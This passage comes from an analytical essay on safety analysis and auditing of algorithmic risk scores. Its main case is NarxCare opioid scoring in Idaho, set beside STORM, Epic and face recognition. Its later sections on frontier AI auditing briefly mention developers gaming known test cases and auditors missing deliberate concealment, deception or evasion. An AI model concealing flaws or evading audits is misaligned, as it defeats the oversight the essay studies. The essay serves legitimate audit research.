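| 10 | Pharmacy → database | Feedback: each drug dispensed | Idaho Legislature, § 37-2730A. Stated | How often are records late or incomplete? |
| 11 | NarxCare → health-record system | Feedback: scores and indicators as data | Bamboo Health, manual 1.0. Stated | Does the receiving software add its own alerts? |
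| 12 | Health-record system → prescriber | Feedback: scores in the header or in a report | Bamboo Health, manual 1.0. Inferred for Idaho | Where does each clinic show them? |
| 13 | Database → state administrator | Feedback: log of searches | Idaho Board of Pharmacy, FAQ, July 1, 2026. Stated | Does an unread report count as a check? |

Some gaps appear only when the documents are compared. Idaho lets a delegate, such as a nurse, do the required check. According to the welcome packet, delegates must use the state's web portal because they cannot search through a health-record system. The packet also lists Patient Alerts, which warn that a patient has passed a state threshold, as unavailable through the health-record connection. According to Bamboo Health's help page on these alerts, delegates cannot see them. So a nurse who checks in the portal sees no alert, and neither does a doctor who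 checks through the health-record system. To get one, the doctor would have to log in to the portal or receive an email.

If that is how it works in Idaho, the alert doesn't reach most of the people who do the checking. The label has to be "inferred", however, and the inference is weak because, according to the same help page, reports that arrive through the health-record connection can include alert flags if the state enables them.

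The question in row 13 arose in a similar way. A connected health-record system searches automatically, and the board counts these searches as checks. McLaren's *Job Aid PDMP and Opioid Review* (2022), a workflow document from a health system outside Idaho, describes a further step, where the state is notified when the provider selects "View Report". It is unclear whether Idaho's log distinguishes automatic searches from opened reports. If it recorded every automatic search as a review, the administrator would have a false process model and believe that prescribers had read reports nobody had opened.

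### Unsafe control actions

The next step is to search the commands in the table for unsafe control actions. Two hazards from the 2022 study, over-prescribing (H-1) and under-prescribing (H-2), are enough for the example.

| No. | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Provided | The prescriber prescribes an opioid while the patient's Narx Scores all read 000 and the patient is taking a benzodiazepine [H-1] |
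| UCA-2 | Not provided | The prescriber does not prescribe an opioid while the patient has severe pain and has seen six prescribers at one clinic in a year [H-2] |
| UCA-3 | Provided | The state administrator switches on state indicators that set no limit on prescribers while a patient is getting overlapping drugs from six of them [H-1] |
| UCA-4 | Too early | The pharmacist dispenses a sedative before the database has received another pharmacy's record of an opioid from the same day [H-1] |
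| UCA-5 | Stopped too soon | The prescriber ends a long-term opioid prescription while the patient is physically dependent on the drug [H-2] |

Most of the contexts come directly from the documents. For UCA-2, six prescribers are exactly enough to set off the default indicator. Bamboo Health gives the example of a man with back pain who had seen 17 prescribers in a year, and points out that a clinic with rotating staff could explain it. Idaho filters its unrequested reports for exceptions such as cancer care. The manual mentions no such filter for the default indicators, so a doctor might still see a warning about a cancer patient whom the state leaves out of its reports.

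UCA-3 depends on a passage in the 2023 manual, according to which the three default indicators disappear from the report once a state configures its own. An administrator who added a warning about methadone could therefore remove the one about multiple prescribers without realizing it. Another passage seems to contradict this, because it describes the default tile as appearing if "any" of the state indicators are inactive. UCA-3 remains in the analysis, and its record includes both passages.

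The sources agree that the delay in UCA-4 exists but differ on its length. According to the 2023 slides, pharmacies have until the end of the next business day to report, while the current statute requires a report by the end of the business day. Under either deadline, a patient can visit two pharmacies in an afternoon before the first has to report. UCA-5 comes mostly from general medical knowledge, although the 2022 study's list of losses includes involuntary discontinuation of medication. An outside group would want a doctor to check UCA-5.

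### One loss scenario

UCA-1 is worth following because the documents explain much of how it could happen. It depends on what 000 means, and the analyst needs the formula to determine that.

To calculate a Narx Score, NarxCare counts a patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and days of overlapping prescriptions over several periods. It converts each count into a rank from 0 to 99 and averages the ranks over the periods. The manual's sample patient has averages of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. Opioid dose has a weight of 3, overlaps have a weight of 2, and everything else counts once:

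(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) ÷ 8 = 63

The patient has two active narcotic prescriptions, so NarxCare appends a 2, making the narcotic score 632. Someone who has never received a controlled drug starts with 00 and has no active prescriptions, so their score is 000.

The 2024 manual says that 000 can also result from missing data. If any of the necessary data are missing, NarxCare does not calculate the Narx Scores and shows 000 instead. Bamboo Health adds that this indicates missing data, not the absence of exposure. A 000 can therefore mean either that the patient has taken nothing or that the patient's exposure is unknown.

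Suppose a woman who takes a prescribed benzodiazepine comes to an urgent care clinic with a badly sprained ankle. The clinic's health-record system searches the database automatically. Some of her data are missing, and three zeros appear next to her blood pressure. The doctor takes the zeros to mean that she has no history of controlled drugs, and prescribes an opioid for three days. Idaho requires no review for a prescription that short, so the doctor does not open her record. Opioids and benzodiazepines together can suppress breathing, and she dies in her sleep.

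Other safeguards might prevent this. The doctor could ask what else she takes, and the pharmacist could notice the combination. The alert for opioids combined with benzodiazepines would come too late, since it appears only after the patient has filled both prescriptions.

The doctor could also easily make this mistake because of an example in the manual. It describes an 18-year-old basketball player with a severe ankle sprain and scores of 000, 000 and 000, and Bamboo Health comments that a controlled drug may be his first exposure. The 2024 manual still includes this example, a few pages after warning that 000 does not mean no exposure.

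The scenario leads to a requirement, which goes into the record with everything that supports it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement SR-1 | NarxCare must display a score it could not calculate differently from a score of zero, and any system that receives the scores must preserve the difference. |
| Traces back to | The scenario above, UCA-1, H-1, and the loss of a patient's life |
| Stated | Missing data appear as 000 (Bamboo Health, manual 2.0, Nov. 15, 2024). No review for prescriptions of three days or less (Idaho Legislature, § 37-2722(f)). |
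| Inferred | A patient with no history also gets 000. |
| Assumed | The prescriber reads 000 as "no history" and does not open the record. |
| Unknown | Which data can be missing, and how often? Does the list of prescriptions still show the benzodiazepine? Which version does Idaho run? |
| Status | Not met, according to manual 2.0 |

The status line separates this entry from most of those in the two published studies, which apply to developers in general. Here a public document shows that the product, as its vendor describes it, does not meet the requirement. A current Bamboo Health help page on Narx Scores describes the same behavior. Two years before this manual, the 2022 team listed a score that defaults to zero among its unsafe control actions.

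The documents also show a step backwards. In the 2023 manual, the Overdose Risk Score does not appear if data are missing, which meets SR-1. In the 2024 manual, it appears as 000. The change log has no separate entry for this change.

Explaining the ambiguity to users does not remove it. Akute Health's *Understanding Narx Scores in Akute*, a help page for health-record software that displays the scores, says that 000 means there was too little data. That is the safer reading, but it would be wrong for the basketball player. Displaying a dash instead of 000 would need no explanation.

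The scenario's value depends on its assumption that prescribers read the zeros that way. Without evidence for that assumption, nobody can say how often the scenario happens, or whether it ever has. The requirement is still justified because it is so easy to meet. A more burdensome one, such as making every clinic open the full record before any opioid prescription, would need better evidence.

### Versions and open questions

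Dates and versions matter when two documents disagree. Version 1.0 of the manual lists the periods for the Narx Scores as two months, six months, 180 days and 365 days. Six months and 180 days are practically the same, and the worked example a few pages later uses 60 days, six months, one year and two years. Bamboo Health updated the list in version 1.1, in December 2023. An analyst who had relied on the first list would have wrongly concluded that an 18-month-old prescription no longer affects a patient's score.

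Sometimes a document's date is uncertain. The code at the foot of each page of the Idaho welcome packet looks like May 15, 2020, but the text uses the name Bamboo Health, and the company was still publishing manuals as Appriss Health in 2021. Somebody must have revised the packet later, so its entries carry the note "date unknown".

A bigger problem is that a model built from a 2023 manual, a 2024 manual and statutes amended in 2025 and 2026 may describe a system that never existed at any one time. The older FAQ helps with the duty to check, since it quotes essentially the same rule as the current statute and appears to date from about 2023. No document does the same for the display of missing scores, and SR-1 applies to Idaho only if the state has moved to the later version.

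When a new manual comes out, the analyst has to recheck every entry that cites the old one. The analyst should keep the old entries, marked as superseded, because an incident from 2023 has to be compared with the system as it was then.

An outsider can resolve some of the open questions by writing a letter. Bamboo Health tells users to ask the state administrator which indicators are switched on, and an outsider can ask the agency the same question or file a public records request. The administrator may also know which version Idaho runs. Bamboo Health is probably the better source on how often data are missing, but neither it nor the administrator may know how doctors read three zeros.

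## The case for adding tests from outside

An analysis made from documents does not distinguish a mistake that happens every day from one that may never happen. STPA deliberately leaves out frequencies, but somebody still has to decide which requirements are worth their cost. A legislator asked to impose a requirement will reasonably want to know how many patients it would protect.

Supporters of adding outside tests accept that documents show where control could fail. They argue that only measurement shows how often it does fail, and that outsiders can measure some of this without the developer's help. Jatho and colleagues, whose studies are the main support for relying on documents, partly agree. They call it "relevant and important to consider how often identified hazardous states are entered", and they took their error rates from Angela Kilby's rebuilt models.

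An outsider can rebuild a score from its published description, compare real scores with an independent measure, or give the system test cases and count the mistakes.

### Rebuilding the Overdose Risk Score

The 2023 NarxCare manual gives a fairly full description of how Bamboo Health built the Overdose Risk Score. The company used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It trained the model on more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who, according to their autopsies, had died of unintentional overdoses. The comparison group was 500,000 patients of matching age and gender who used controlled drugs in the same period, 2013 to 2016, and did not die of an overdose.

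All nine inputs come from the prescription database. The total opioid dose over the past year carries the most weight, at 25 to 30 percent, followed by the number of pharmacies. The rest cover prescribers, sedative doses, very high daily opioid doses and older prescriptions. Bamboo Health lists the inputs in order of weight but does not publish the formula, so nobody can calculate a patient's score from the manual. But a researcher with similar data can train a new model on the same inputs and see how well it does.

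In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) did this with California's prescription database and a commercial collection of insurance claims. Neither source had overdose deaths they could use as the outcome to predict, so they chose a substitute for each.

| | California prescriptions, 2010–2023 | Insurance claims, 2006–2022 |
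|---|---|---|
| Records | About 33.5 million | About 1.6 million |
| Outcome to predict | The patient receives medication for opioid use disorder | A diagnosis code for an opioid-related adverse event |
| How common it is | About 1% | About 11% |
| Main gaps | Diagnoses; much of the methadone from treatment clinics | Pharmacies; patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes |
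| Precision of the rebuilt models | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.20 to 0.32 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Bamboo Health reports 0.75 for its model, far above any value in the table. Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by training random forests, boosted decision trees and several kinds of neural network in addition to logistic regression. They also added facts about each patient's neighborhood, such as income, education and racial composition, and used standard techniques for training on rare outcomes.

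They suggest that Bamboo Health may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome leaked into its training data, but they do not conclude that the vendor's figure is wrong. They also warn that the differences in data and outcomes limit the comparison.

### Why both precision figures can be right

A simpler explanation for most of the gap is that precision depends on how common the outcome is among the people tested. Calculating precision takes three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the score flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the score does not flag. Prevalence is the share of everyone tested who has the outcome.

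precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Bamboo Health reports a sensitivity of 57 percent and a specificity of 81 percent. Among 10,000 patients, of whom 1 percent have the outcome, the score would flag 57 of the 100 who have it and 19 percent of the other 9,900, which is 1,881 people. Precision would be 57 out of 1,938, or 2.9 percent. If 11 percent had the outcome, the score would correctly flag 627 people and wrongly flag 1,691, and precision would rise to 27 percent.

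The same model reaches 75 percent precision only if half the people tested have the outcome. Bamboo Health's fourth figure, the share of unflagged people who do not have the outcome, also fits an even split. The company therefore seems to have calculated precision on equal numbers of people who had died and people who had not, a mix that no doctor has among their patients. Its training data contained about 100 people who had not died for each one who had.

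The plain logistic regression that Wang and colleagues trained on the published inputs performed much like the original:

| Prevalence | Precision of Bamboo Health's model, by calculation | Precision of the rebuilt logistic regression, as measured | Sensitivity and specificity of the rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | – | – |
| About 11% | 27% | 20% | 55% and 75% |
| About 1% | 2.9% | 2% | 60% and 72% |

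The remaining differences are small and have plenty of ordinary explanations. The claims data do not identify pharmacies, so that model lacked the input with the second-highest weight. Wang and colleagues' list of inputs also omits the dose of sedatives, which accounts for two of the nine inputs in the manual. In the California data, a person who is addicted but gets no treatment counts as a false alarm.

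So the reconstruction gives little reason to suspect a hidden ingredient. It does confirm that when an outcome is rare, a model of this kind mostly flags people who do not have it. Overdose death is rarer than either substitute. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 106,699 drug overdose deaths in the United States in 2021, about one for every 3,000 inhabitants. Patients on controlled drugs presumably face a higher risk. But even at one death per 1,000 patients, the precision of Bamboo Health's model would be 0.3 percent.

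The arithmetic also adds a loss scenario to the hazard analysis. Bamboo Health's 2024 manual reports "a precision of 73% and a recall of 75%" for a newer version of the score (recall is another word for sensitivity). A doctor could easily take this to mean that about three in four high-scoring patients will die of an overdose, and end a long-term prescription as a result. The manual states a few lines later that the score does not predict whether a patient will die, but giving the precision at a realistic death rate would be a better safeguard.

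### What the vendor's own tables reveal

The most damaging measurement of the older score comes from Bamboo Health's own 2023 manual, which includes a check on data from another state, with about 400 overdose deaths and 32,000 other patients between 2017 and 2023. The sensitivity was 63 percent and the specificity 41 percent, so the score flagged 63 percent of the people who died and 59 percent of the people who did not, which is hardly better than chance. At a prevalence of 1 percent, its precision would be 1.1 percent.

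Bamboo Health gives reasons for this. By then, illegal opioids, which the prescription database does not record, caused many more of the deaths. More patients were also taking medication for opioid use disorder, which can raise the score because some of these drugs count as large doses of morphine. The company urged users to ask about the newer version. Patients who scored 600 or above had 4.4 times the odds of death of those who scored below 200, but more than half of the people who died had scored below 200.

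The newer version has ten inputs, including age and gender. Its summary figures for the same kind of check are much better, with a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 73 percent, but they are hard to reconcile with the table below them in the manual. In that table, a cut-off of 300 would flag 300 of the 400 patients who died, matching the stated sensitivity, but also about 20,000 of the 31,200 other patients, giving a specificity of 36 percent. A cut-off of 400 gives a specificity of 78 percent but a sensitivity of only 30 percent.

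No cut-off within the 300s plausibly produces both stated figures, because all 180 people who died with scores in that range would have to score above it while almost nine in ten of the other patients in the range scored below it. Bamboo Health may have used different samples for the summary and the table, and an outsider could ask the company whether it did. Until the company answers, nobody should quote the 75 and the 73 as the newer score's performance in another state.

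The newer version also limits what the 2026 reconstruction can establish, because Wang and colleagues rebuilt the older one. Their California method would not be easy to apply to the newer version, because it treats medication for opioid use disorder as the outcome to predict, and a history of such medication is now the largest input, at about 30 percent of the total weight.

### Kilby's models and a stricter cut-off

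A program can reduce false alarms by flagging only the highest scores. Kilby, an economist, tested the effect of this years before Wang and colleagues. Jatho and colleagues report that 11 percent of the patients with the top 1 percent of scores were true positives, and that they made up 37 percent of all true positives in the population.

Those figures put the prevalence of the outcome at about 0.3 percent. Among 100,000 patients, the top 1 percent would be 1,000 people, of whom 110 would be true positives. If those 110 are 37 percent of all patients who had the outcome, about 297 patients had it.

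By statistical standards this is a good model, because a flagged patient is 37 times as likely as the average patient to have the outcome. It still wrongly flags 890 people and misses 187 of the 297 who have the outcome. Northeastern University's *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* quotes Kilby's comparison of the task to "trying to find a needle in a haystack". A better algorithm would help somewhat, but the outcome would still be rare.

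Kilby's models were not NarxCare either. They are most useful for estimating roughly how often two entries in the 2022 analysis of the prescription score occur. With the cut-off at the top 1 percent, for every patient the model rightly flags, about eight get a score that is too high and between one and two get a score that is too low. A pharmacy that refused everyone in the top 1 percent would therefore mostly refuse patients the model had wrongly flagged.

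Rebuilding can also be a way to study effects that take years to appear. *FairSense* (2025) describes a simulation in which patients with higher opioid risk scores go on to make more hospital visits. The simulation tracks whether the average scores of two groups diverge. The link between scores and visits is an assumption of the simulation, so the result shows what would follow if patients behaved that way. Checking whether they do would require patient records.

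### Comparing real scores with a questionnaire

Someone can always object that a rebuilt model differs from the real product. Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) avoided that problem in *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program* by using real scores. They recruited adults who were picking up opioids at 19 pharmacies of a national chain and compared each person's narcotic score with their results on a World Health Organization questionnaire about alcohol, smoking and drug use. According to Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2024), the study had 1,523 participants and the pharmacies were Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. The US National Institutes of Health funded the study.

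| | Questionnaire: low risk | Questionnaire: moderate or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narcotic score: low risk | 37.0% | 13.4% |
| Narcotic score: moderate or high risk | 17.2% | 32.3% |

The score and the questionnaire agree for 69.3 percent of the participants. Chance alone would produce about 50 percent agreement, because both measures put roughly half the people in each group. Cochran and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and they call the validity "fair". The four cells alone would give a kappa of 0.39, so the researchers may have calculated it on a finer grouping.

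About a third of the people the score flagged were at low risk according to the questionnaire. The score also missed 29 percent of those the questionnaire put at moderate or high risk. Nearly half the participants were at moderate or high risk on the questionnaire, so rarity is not the problem that it was for overdose deaths.

Cochran and colleagues nevertheless credit the score with "high accuracy (86.5%)". That figure is the sum of three cells of the table, including the false positives. They reason that the wrongly flagged patients also needed attention. These patients more often reported a disability (odds ratio 3.12) and worse pain than other participants did, so a pharmacist who looked into the flag might discover pain that wasn't being treated properly.

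This works only if the pharmacist looks into it. If the pharmacist refuses the prescription, people with disabilities and severe pain lose their medicine, which is the worst form of the under-prescribing hazard. A study of documents could have predicted that some patients would get inappropriate scores, but it took a test on real patients to find that the errors fall most heavily on people in pain. Bamboo Health's summary of the study describes NarxCare as effective but omits the error rates.

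The questionnaire is an imperfect measure, because people may be reluctant to admit drug use while they wait for an opioid, and risky use isn't the same as an overdose. Cochran and colleagues also used machine learning to find the best thresholds for the score, and a pharmacy that chose its own thresholds would probably see more errors.

Few other tests of real scores are public. McElfresh and colleagues found three studies of the Overdose Risk Score, but no analysis of how it performs for different groups of patients. In those studies, which used small samples of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, the score was somewhat predictive, about as good as simple "red flag" rules. Health systems can run much larger checks on scores they use themselves, but these require inside access. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, for example, covers 704,764 patients.

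McElfresh and colleagues also separate technical validation, which tests whether a score is accurate, from clinical validation, which tests whether using it changes what happens to patients. They reported that, as of 2023, nobody had clinically evaluated the Overdose Risk Score. Even a perfect reconstruction of the score would not provide clinical validation, because it would not show how doctors act on the score.

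### Testing the output directly

A tester who has face recognition software and photographs of known people can count the software's mistakes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, does this on a large scale. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own photographs.

The company in the 2023 police study advertised accuracy of more than 99 percent, citing NIST testing standards. For this claim, Jatho and colleagues refer to a December 2022 report from NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. That report is about verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. An investigator with a picture from a security camera usually has the harder task of searching a whole database for a face.

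A program that wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons would have an excellent result in a verification test, but at the same rate, a search through the company's 30 billion photos would produce about 30,000 false matches. The company can require a closer resemblance before reporting a match, but the program will then miss more of the people it should find. NIST evaluates searches separately from verification, and a police department should ask for the search evaluation results for a database as close as possible in size to the one it will use.

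The submitted algorithm may also differ from the product. A company has an incentive to submit its best version, and it may have changed the product since. NIST selects the photographs for its tests, while an investigator may have only a dark, blurred image of a face from above. The police department or the vendor decides how many candidates appear on the screen and how similar they must be to the face in the investigator's image. If the company's database has the wrong name attached to a photo, even a correct match will lead investigators to the wrong person.

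A laboratory result is therefore relevant to only some of the 32 unsafe control actions in the police study, such as those about match thresholds. Before relying on a result, an outsider should record the algorithm's name and version, the test date, the task and the threshold, then check which of these apply to the product in use. A customer could also run photographs of consenting volunteers through the working system, with the settings its investigators use.

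NarxCare does not give outsiders this kind of access. According to Bamboo Health, only state-authorized users can access it, and patients cannot see it directly. But patients can ask the state for their own prescription records, which NarxCare uses. A patient whose doctor mentions a narcotic score of 632 could check whether two narcotic prescriptions were active that day. Checking the first two digits, 63, would require the state's full reference tables, and the manual prints only examples of those.

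## The case that only inside access will do

An outside test can measure how often a system makes errors, but it rarely shows why they happen. Wang and colleagues could suggest why their rebuilt models had much lower precision than Bamboo Health reported, but only the company knows how it calculated its figure. Supporters of inside access think this problem is normal for machine learning. To prevent a harm, an engineer has to know its cause, which may lie in data and training choices that neither documents nor outputs reveal.

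### Causes that lie in the training

Suppose an infusion pump's screen reads 1.2 millilitres per hour and the pump delivers 2. The pump violates its specification, and the design drawings show which parts could be responsible. A learned model has no specification in this sense. Its developers choose examples, a quantity to optimize and a training method, and the computer derives the model's rule from those. If the rule is bad, the cause may be an example that nobody thought to include.

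NarxCare's older Overdose Risk Score, for example, performed poorly on later data. Bamboo Health attributes this partly to changes in overdose deaths since the years its training data covers. Nobody could find that cause by studying a patient's score, and outsiders know the training years only because Bamboo Health published them.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* makes the general argument for inside access. Only two of the 31 studies it surveys modeled the system's development as well as its operation. It therefore introduces DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that adds the developers' work to the control structure and divides the model into its layers, the successive stages in which a neural network processes data.

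The worked example is an emergency brake for cars. Its program learns by reinforcement, trying actions in a simulator and receiving rewards or penalties. An ordinary STPA of the brake in use would list the program's failure to send the right signal. DeepSTPA traces that failure further back. A developer might write a reward that penalizes collisions but leaves out a secondary goal, so the program never learns to pursue it. Or one of the layers that process the input might discard too much information about the road.

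In the paper, DeepSTPA's inventors rate their own method as comprehensive at finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as more expensive and more difficult. They base the ratings on a comparison of their analysis of the brake with another team's earlier analysis using ordinary STPA.

The example is also weaker support for inside access than it seems. The braking program comes from another group's 2017 research paper, so the analysts could work from a public description. Like Jatho and colleagues, they could list the mistakes developers might make. But somebody has to see the reward function, the training data or the record of decisions to find out which of those mistakes the developers made.

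### Levels of access

Some insiders can see much more than others. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies this scheme to NarxCare.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could add for NarxCare |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Enter inputs and read the outputs | How much one more prescription changes a score |
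| Grey-box | See some of the internal values | The probability behind an Overdose Risk Score |
| White-box | See everything inside the model, and retrain it | The exact weight of each input |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documentation and internal evaluations | How often data are missing; which patients the company used for its accuracy figures |

Advocates of inside access object to black-box audits mainly because a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries proves that there are no others. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

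Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for a pattern. White-box access lets the auditor examine the numbers the model computes internally while it talks to conservatives and to liberals. If even a program trained for the purpose cannot distinguish the two groups from those numbers, the chatbot is unlikely to treat them differently, and this evidence extends to conversations the auditor never tried.

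How much this objection matters depends on the model. An outsider allowed to enter invented patients into a model as simple as the older Overdose Risk Score could change one input at a time and probably recover most of the formula. The objection applies in full to face-recognition programs, which normally use neural networks with millions of weights. For NarxCare, outside-the-box access would be the most useful because it would provide information missing from the manuals.

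Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their analyses through an interface that never releases the model, or work at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements.

Later work mostly agrees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests varying the depth of access, with black-box access for a minor update and grey-box access for a model much more capable than the last. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) present the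 most detailed scheme, with four levels of assurance for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They also estimate costs, but call the estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
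| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; staff interviews; records of decisions and incidents; part of the training data | Problems in whatever they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | The whole model; all training data; authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | In addition, several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident logs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

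As of January 2026, only the first level was achievable. At that level, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, so much of their work is still document analysis, but of documents the public cannot read.

### Two opioid scores with the patients' records

The best evidence for inside access comes from studies of two scores that serve much the same purpose as NarxCare's. In both studies, the researchers had the scored patients' records.

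The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the US veterans' hospitals, developed the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) to estimate a patient's risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event. McElfresh and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs, compare STORM with NarxCare as of 2023.

| | NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score | STORM |
|---|---|---|
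| Stated purpose | "Raising awareness", according to marketing; specific actions for each range of scores, according to user guides | Choosing patients whose cases staff should review |
| Test of accuracy | Three studies of small groups in three states | 1,135,601 patients, almost everyone with a VHA opioid prescription in 2010 |
| Accuracy for different groups | No public analysis | Worse for older, non-white and female veterans |
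| Effect on patients | Never evaluated | Evaluated in randomized designs |

*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* explains the randomization. In March 2018, the VHA told its medical centers to review the case of every patient in the top 1 percent of scores. It also told a randomly chosen half of the centers that they would get extra support and oversight if they reviewed too few. Each center later had to extend the reviews to the top 5 percent, either early or late, with the timing assigned at random. Researchers could therefore compare patients with similar scores at centers that had expanded their reviews and centers that had not.

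The resulting trial covered 44,042 patients whose risk scores ranked between the top 1 and the top 5 percent. The wider mandate reduced their odds of dying within about four months by 22 percent, although only 30 percent of them got the review. It had no significant effect on recorded overdoses, falls and other serious events. The researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial had started, so the result on deaths needs confirmation. Still, the trial provides direct evidence about what happens to patients when a hospital acts on a risk score.

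An auditor with complete access to STORM's code could not have produced the trial's findings, because the trial required an organization that could give orders to 140 medical centers and follow their patients afterwards. Bamboo Health has no such authority over the clinics that use NarxCare, so even the vendor would need a state or a large health system to run a comparable trial.

Even with inside knowledge of STORM, the VHA had updated the model only once by 2023, using data from 2014 and 2015, and was still trying to reduce the differences between groups.

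The second score belongs to Epic, which sells electronic health record software. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems who had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder. The researchers checked whether such a diagnosis or an opioid overdose was recorded for each patient within 12 months of the score.

| | Diagnosis or overdose within 12 months | Neither |
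|---|---|---|
| High risk according to the score | 185 | 2,480 |
| Low risk according to the score | 2,177 | 699,926 |

The score ranks patients well. Its c-statistic is 0.815, which means that a randomly chosen patient who had an event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the score classified only 185 of the 2,362 patients with an event as high risk, a sensitivity of 7.8 percent. Of the patients it classified as high risk, 6.9 percent had an event.

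The two results are compatible because the c-statistic covers every possible cut-off, while sensitivity depends on the one in use. Epic's cut-off put 99.6 percent of patients in the low-risk group. The cut-off is only part of the explanation, because a perfect score could have identified all 2,362 patients without flagging more people. The model also underestimated the risk of the patients who went on to have an event.

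No manual would have revealed this. Epic could have printed a c-statistic from its own tests, and a hospital would have taken it as good news. The 7.8 percent depends on who these clinics' patients were, how their doctors recorded diagnoses, and what happened to each patient in the year after the score. The important cell for a hazard analysis is the 2,177. An analyst could have learned from a manual that a low score might falsely reassure a doctor, but needed the records to learn that more than nine in ten of the patients who had an event had been in the low-risk group.

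The three health systems were Epic's customers, and the data came from their records. The study does not report examining Epic's code or training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that the debate about access to models has neglected how much data auditors need. In the Epic study, the data were enough to find a serious weakness but not to explain it.

### What developers can add to an STPA

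An analyst outside a company usually draws its developers as one or two boxes in the control structure. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google Research, could show them in more detail in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). To analyze products that generate images from written descriptions, they held hour-long interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models, and workshops with 15 artists who used them.

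The structure drawn from the interviews has two teams. A "responsible ML" team decides what the training data may contain, and a product team builds the filters and the model. With two teams, the commands between them can also go wrong. If the responsible ML team sends its requirements too late, the product team cannot build the filters in time, and harmful pictures may remain in the training data.

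Rismani and colleagues found another weakness in the finished product, where one filter checks each image before the user sees it. In the structure they drew, the product team never receives the filter's results, so it could keep setting the wrong limits on the image model without noticing. They explain that the literature seldom discusses such problems because companies treat their internal processes as confidential.

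But their study also supports the other side. They found more than 50 potential hazards and failures without details of the image model itself. For the steps in preparing training data, they relied on a public data card, in which Google describes the data behind its model Parti. One of those steps removes text that is not in English. They saw, as any reader of the card could have, that such a filter might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalized groups, and that artists from those groups might then find the product less useful.

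They also had to assume some of the division of duties between the two teams, and they present the whole analysis as an illustration. An outside group could also have invited the artists, whose concerns shaped the list of losses. The analysis required the developers mainly for information about who hands what to whom inside a company.

### Refusals, contracts and a narrow view

Companies can refuse to give inside access. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that without a legal requirement, developers have strong incentives to limit access, since an audit might expose poor performance and lead to lawsuits. *Access Denied* (2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that it takes "extraordinary efforts" to get enough access for a thorough analysis. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most evaluators of leading AI models had the same access as ordinary users.

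This has begun to change at the largest AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that companies including Google and Meta have until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

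None of these arrangements obliges a company like Bamboo Health to give anyone inside access. If a hazard analysis had to wait for that access, patients' groups would have no analysis to show a state legislature in the meantime. The requirement that NarxCare display a missing score differently from a score of zero came from public manuals, and it would be no more justified if an auditor had drawn it from the code.

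A company that gives evaluators inside access normally sets terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree on access rights before the review begins, so that the developer cannot withdraw them if the findings become uncomfortable. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence. Evaluators who hope for more work from the same company may soften their reports.

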